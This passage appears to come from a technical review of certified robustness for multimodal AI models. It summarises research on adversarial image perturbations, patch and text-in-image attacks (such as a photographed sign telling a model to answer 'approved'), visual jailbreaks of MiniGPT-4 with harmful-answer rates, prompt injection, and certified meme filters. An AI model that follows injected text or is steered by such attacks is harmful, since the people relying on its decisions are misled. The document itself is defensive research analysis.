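Blum and colleagues conclude that as images get larger, the required noise will eventually obscure their content. Cohen and colleagues had argued in 2019 that larger images tolerate more noise. Both points hold. Doubling an image's width and height doubles √d, so the defender needs twice the noise to guarantee the same shift per value. But averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels halves the noise, which restores the small image at its old noise level.

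Higher resolution therefore gives larger radii only if the small version of the image still contains enough detail to answer the question. Even then, the larger radii don't cover a change of more grey levels in each pixel value.

### Resistance beyond the proven radius

Real networks are usually less fragile than the worst case in the theorem. The revised version of *Feature-Space Smoothing*, by Xia and colleagues, compares the certified protection of image features with how they hold up under real attacks. For a CLIP encoder at σ = 0.5, the paper certifies that the features keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original features within an average radius of 0.455. Xia and colleagues then attacked the protected encoder directly, with full access to the denoiser and the other added parts.

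All the features stayed above 0.5 against attacks of length 1, and 98.0% did at length 2. The share fell to 58.2% at length 4 and 5.4% at length 8. Measured protection therefore extended several times beyond the certified radius, but it had almost disappeared before length 12.2, the most an attack can reach by changing each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. A weaker attack left 79.8% of the features above 0.5 at length 8, so testing with that attack alone would have greatly overstated the protection.

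Qi and colleagues found that denoising gave some protection against even larger changes. They added noise to their adversarial images once and removed it with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The share of toxic replies to provocative prompts was 34.8% with the clean panda image and 67.2% after an attack of up to 64 grey levels. Denoising lowered the share to between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise. For the attack of up to 16 levels, the share fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%.

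These images were made to fool the undefended model. An attacker who accounts for the denoiser may do better, and no certificate limits how much better.

### Changes that a pixel radius hardly limits

A patch attack can change a small area of an image by any amount. Turning a 32-by-32-pixel square from black to white affects 2% of a 224-by-224 image, but the change has length 55. A certified radius of 3.2 covers a black-to-white change in at most three pixels. One experiment in *Adversarial Confusion Attack* altered only a 224-by-224 region of a larger image. When the attacker had full access to the models, this tripled their uncertainty about the next word.

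Adding text to an image also changes it by far more than the certified radius. Writing ten letters of 20 black pixels each on a white background changes the image by an L2 distance of about 24. A better denoiser doesn't help, because it is supposed to preserve legible text. If a photograph contains a sign instructing the model to reply "approved", the sign may remain readable in every noisy copy. The vote would then be unanimous, and the defender would receive a certificate with a large radius for the attacker's answer.

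A harmful request with an unaltered image involves no pixel change. With the clean panda image, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers between 20.0% and 50.1% of the time, depending on the category of request. Smoothing can certify that a model's behaviour is stable, but it doesn't make the model refuse a request it would normally answer.

The usual certificate also assumes that the prompt stays the same, so a pixel certificate gives no protection against adversarial text. Qi and colleagues tested an attack that used 32 adversarial tokens in place of the image. It raised the share of harmful answers from 26.2% to 58.5% for requests for attacks on identity groups and from 48.9% to 68.9% for disinformation. For violence it lowered the share from 50.1% to 24.0%, so the text attack was less reliable than the altered image.

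A certified radius leaves out most of the attacks covered in the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. Of the 65 studies the survey tabulates, 20 mainly deal with making a model's answers wrong, 21 with bypassing its safety training, 14 with controlling it through injected instructions and 11 with tampering with its training (one study counts twice). Pixel certificates address some of the attacks in the first group and a few jailbreaks that rely on very small changes. For injected instructions, the survey recommends other defences, such as keeping instructions separate from untrusted content and restricting which tools a model can use.

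### Certifying image and text changes together

The meme filter of Delattre and colleagues adds noise to both the image and the text to cover attacks that change both. In the part of the text where an attacker could append tokens, it replaces each token with a random one with probability β (25% in the main experiments).

The theorem finds the worst case for changes to the image and text together, because a separate certificate for each wouldn't be enough. An attacker could use the image to push the vote close to the threshold and then use the text to push it over, even if neither change would succeed alone.

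1. For every possible noisy input, calculate how likely the attacked post is to produce it, divided by how likely the original post is to produce it. The text and image noise are independent, so this ratio is the text ratio γ(z) multiplied by an image ratio.
2. Find the base classifier that is most favourable to the attacker. It answers "Unsafe" only on inputs whose ratio is below a cut-off t, because the attack makes these inputs rarer. Choose t so that the classifier answers "Unsafe" on a share p of the noisy copies of the original post.
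3. Calculate how often this classifier answers "Unsafe" on the attacked post. If the share is above the filter's threshold τ, the filter still flags the post.

For an image change of length r, steps 2 and 3 become

Σ P(z) · Φ(a(z)) = p, where a(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · (ln t − ln γ(z))

share under attack = Σ P′(z) · Φ(a(z) − r/σ)

The sums run over all noisy texts z, and P and P′ are the probabilities of getting z from the original and the attacked text. If the text doesn't change, γ(z) is always 1 and the share under attack becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), as in ordinary smoothing. With text alone, many noisy inputs have the same ratio, so there may be no cut-off that gives exactly p. Continuous image noise makes the calculation easier by breaking these ties.

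The text guarantee covers so few appended tokens because the random replacement has to remove all of them to rule out their influence. If the attacker appends d tokens, this happens with probability β^d. In the worst case, the base classifier outputs "Safe" whenever at least one of them survives, so the guaranteed share of "Unsafe" votes can't be much above β^d, which is 25% for one token, 1.6% for three and 0.1% for five.

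A majority vote couldn't certify even one appended token at this β. The filter can certify several only because its threshold is as low as 0.0046%. Sampling error also limits this setting to certifying at most five tokens. At the failure probability of 0.01 that Delattre and colleagues use, 10,000 unanimous votes still allow a true "Safe" share of up to 0.046%, which is more than the 0.024% left by six tokens. In the experiments, almost no certificates remained at five tokens or more.

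The averages in the table come from 100 memes on which at least one method certified something, so they leave out the memes with no certificate.

| Smoothing | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76, with one appended token | 3.07 |

Covering changes to both the image and the text reduces the image radius only slightly when the attacker adds one token. For an image change of length 0.5 and three added tokens, the filter certified 38% of the memes at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. Delattre and colleagues also tested the filter on a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 examples. Only 7.5% of these were unsafe purely because of the combination of image and text, but the average radius and number of tokens for that group were similar to those for the memes.

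If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the text, the combined method's guarantee covers an average of only 0.33 tokens. This is partly because one word can reverse the meaning of a meme, as when "hate" replaces "love". A good filter should change its answer in such a case, so a larger certificate wouldn't always be desirable.

A higher β lets the certificate cover more appended tokens, but the filter then uses less of the text. At β = 100%, the certificate covered all eight appended tokens that Delattre and colleagues considered, but for only 41% of the examples, compared with 71% at β = 25%. Replacing every appended token at random has much the same effect as deleting them all.

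They also attacked the smoothed filter on 20 memes, using changes within the certified limits. On average, the filter apparently classified about 74% of the noisy copies as "Safe". It still flagged the memes because its threshold was low, but a majority vote would usually have let them through.

### Hidden parts and changes in meaning

*MMCert* (2024) covers a different perturbation set. As Delattre and colleagues describe it, the method runs the model many times on random parts of the input and combines the answers. The attacker may change a limited number of image patches and words in any way, so a sticker's area matters but its contrast doesn't. If each run shows the model 5% of the patches, about 60% of the runs will include none of ten altered patches. The attack can affect only the other 40% or so of the votes, so a class that normally wins more than 90% would keep its majority.

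Certifying a model by hiding parts of its input suits tasks in which many parts point to the same answer. But hateful memes often depend on one detail in the image and one or two words. When Delattre and colleagues hid half of each meme, the average share of "Unsafe" votes fell to 12%. They report that a version of MMCert certified none of the 100 memes.

That comparison appears to be unfair. An average of 12% is possible only if at least 12 of the memes had far more "Unsafe" votes than the 0.0046% that the other filter requires. Delattre and colleagues must therefore have applied a stricter threshold to MMCert than to their own method. Their explanation for MMCert's difficulty with memes is still plausible, but the score of zero is weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

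Yang and colleagues' semantic certificates cover a path between two text descriptions instead of a set of pixel changes. They rely on the assumptions that cosine similarity measures how strongly an image shows a property and that everything unrelated to the two descriptions stays fixed. An attacker can break the second assumption by changing several things at once.

### A meme filter and a robot

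Critics of small-norm certificates argue that attackers can make larger changes. Defenders answer that a proven minimum of robustness is still valuable when the output is a fixed decision, such as a moderation verdict or a robot command. Seferis and colleagues make this argument but acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover text changes or many image changes. Which side is right depends on what limits the attacker in a given deployment.

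On a platform that checks memes before publishing them, the uploader controls the whole image and the caption, and only needs other people to understand the message. Adding a black border five pixels wide to a white 224-by-224 image is a change of length 115, about 30 times the meme filter's average certified radius. A new caption can easily add more than three tokens. The certificate rules out evasion through noise of about two grey levels, but the uploader could use eight without most people noticing.

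The critics are largely right about this platform. The platform has to test its filter against borders, crops, stickers and new captions, because those are the easiest ways to evade it. A certificate could help the platform compare two filters, but it shouldn't treat the radius as an estimate of how hard a filter is to evade.

The defenders have a better case with a robot that chooses from a short list of commands while an operator watches the same video. An attacker who has compromised the connection between the camera and the model can't replace the whole frame without alerting the operator, so the change has to be inconspicuous. If the robot runs a public model, the attacker may also have the weights, and without smoothing, a very small change might be enough to turn "stop" into "forward".

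The robot can also use a low threshold, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed one. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies produce "stop" at σ = 0.5. A majority vote guarantees that command within a radius of 0.64. If the robot stops whenever at least 1% of the copies produce "stop", the radius grows to 1.80. The guarantee then covers every attack that changes each value by up to about 1.2 grey levels, but the robot also makes more false stops.

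But the operator would probably miss a change of eight grey levels too, so the certificate covers only the smallest invisible changes. It also doesn't cover a misleading sign placed in front of the camera. If tampering with the connection is the main concern, a cryptographic signature on each frame would detect changes of any size without running the model thousands of times.

The robot's manufacturer could still use certificates before deployment. It could certify recorded frames in which the robot has to stop, then pick out those with a small radius or none. In these frames the command depends on a narrow vote, and they show where the model needs more training or the robot needs a second sensor.
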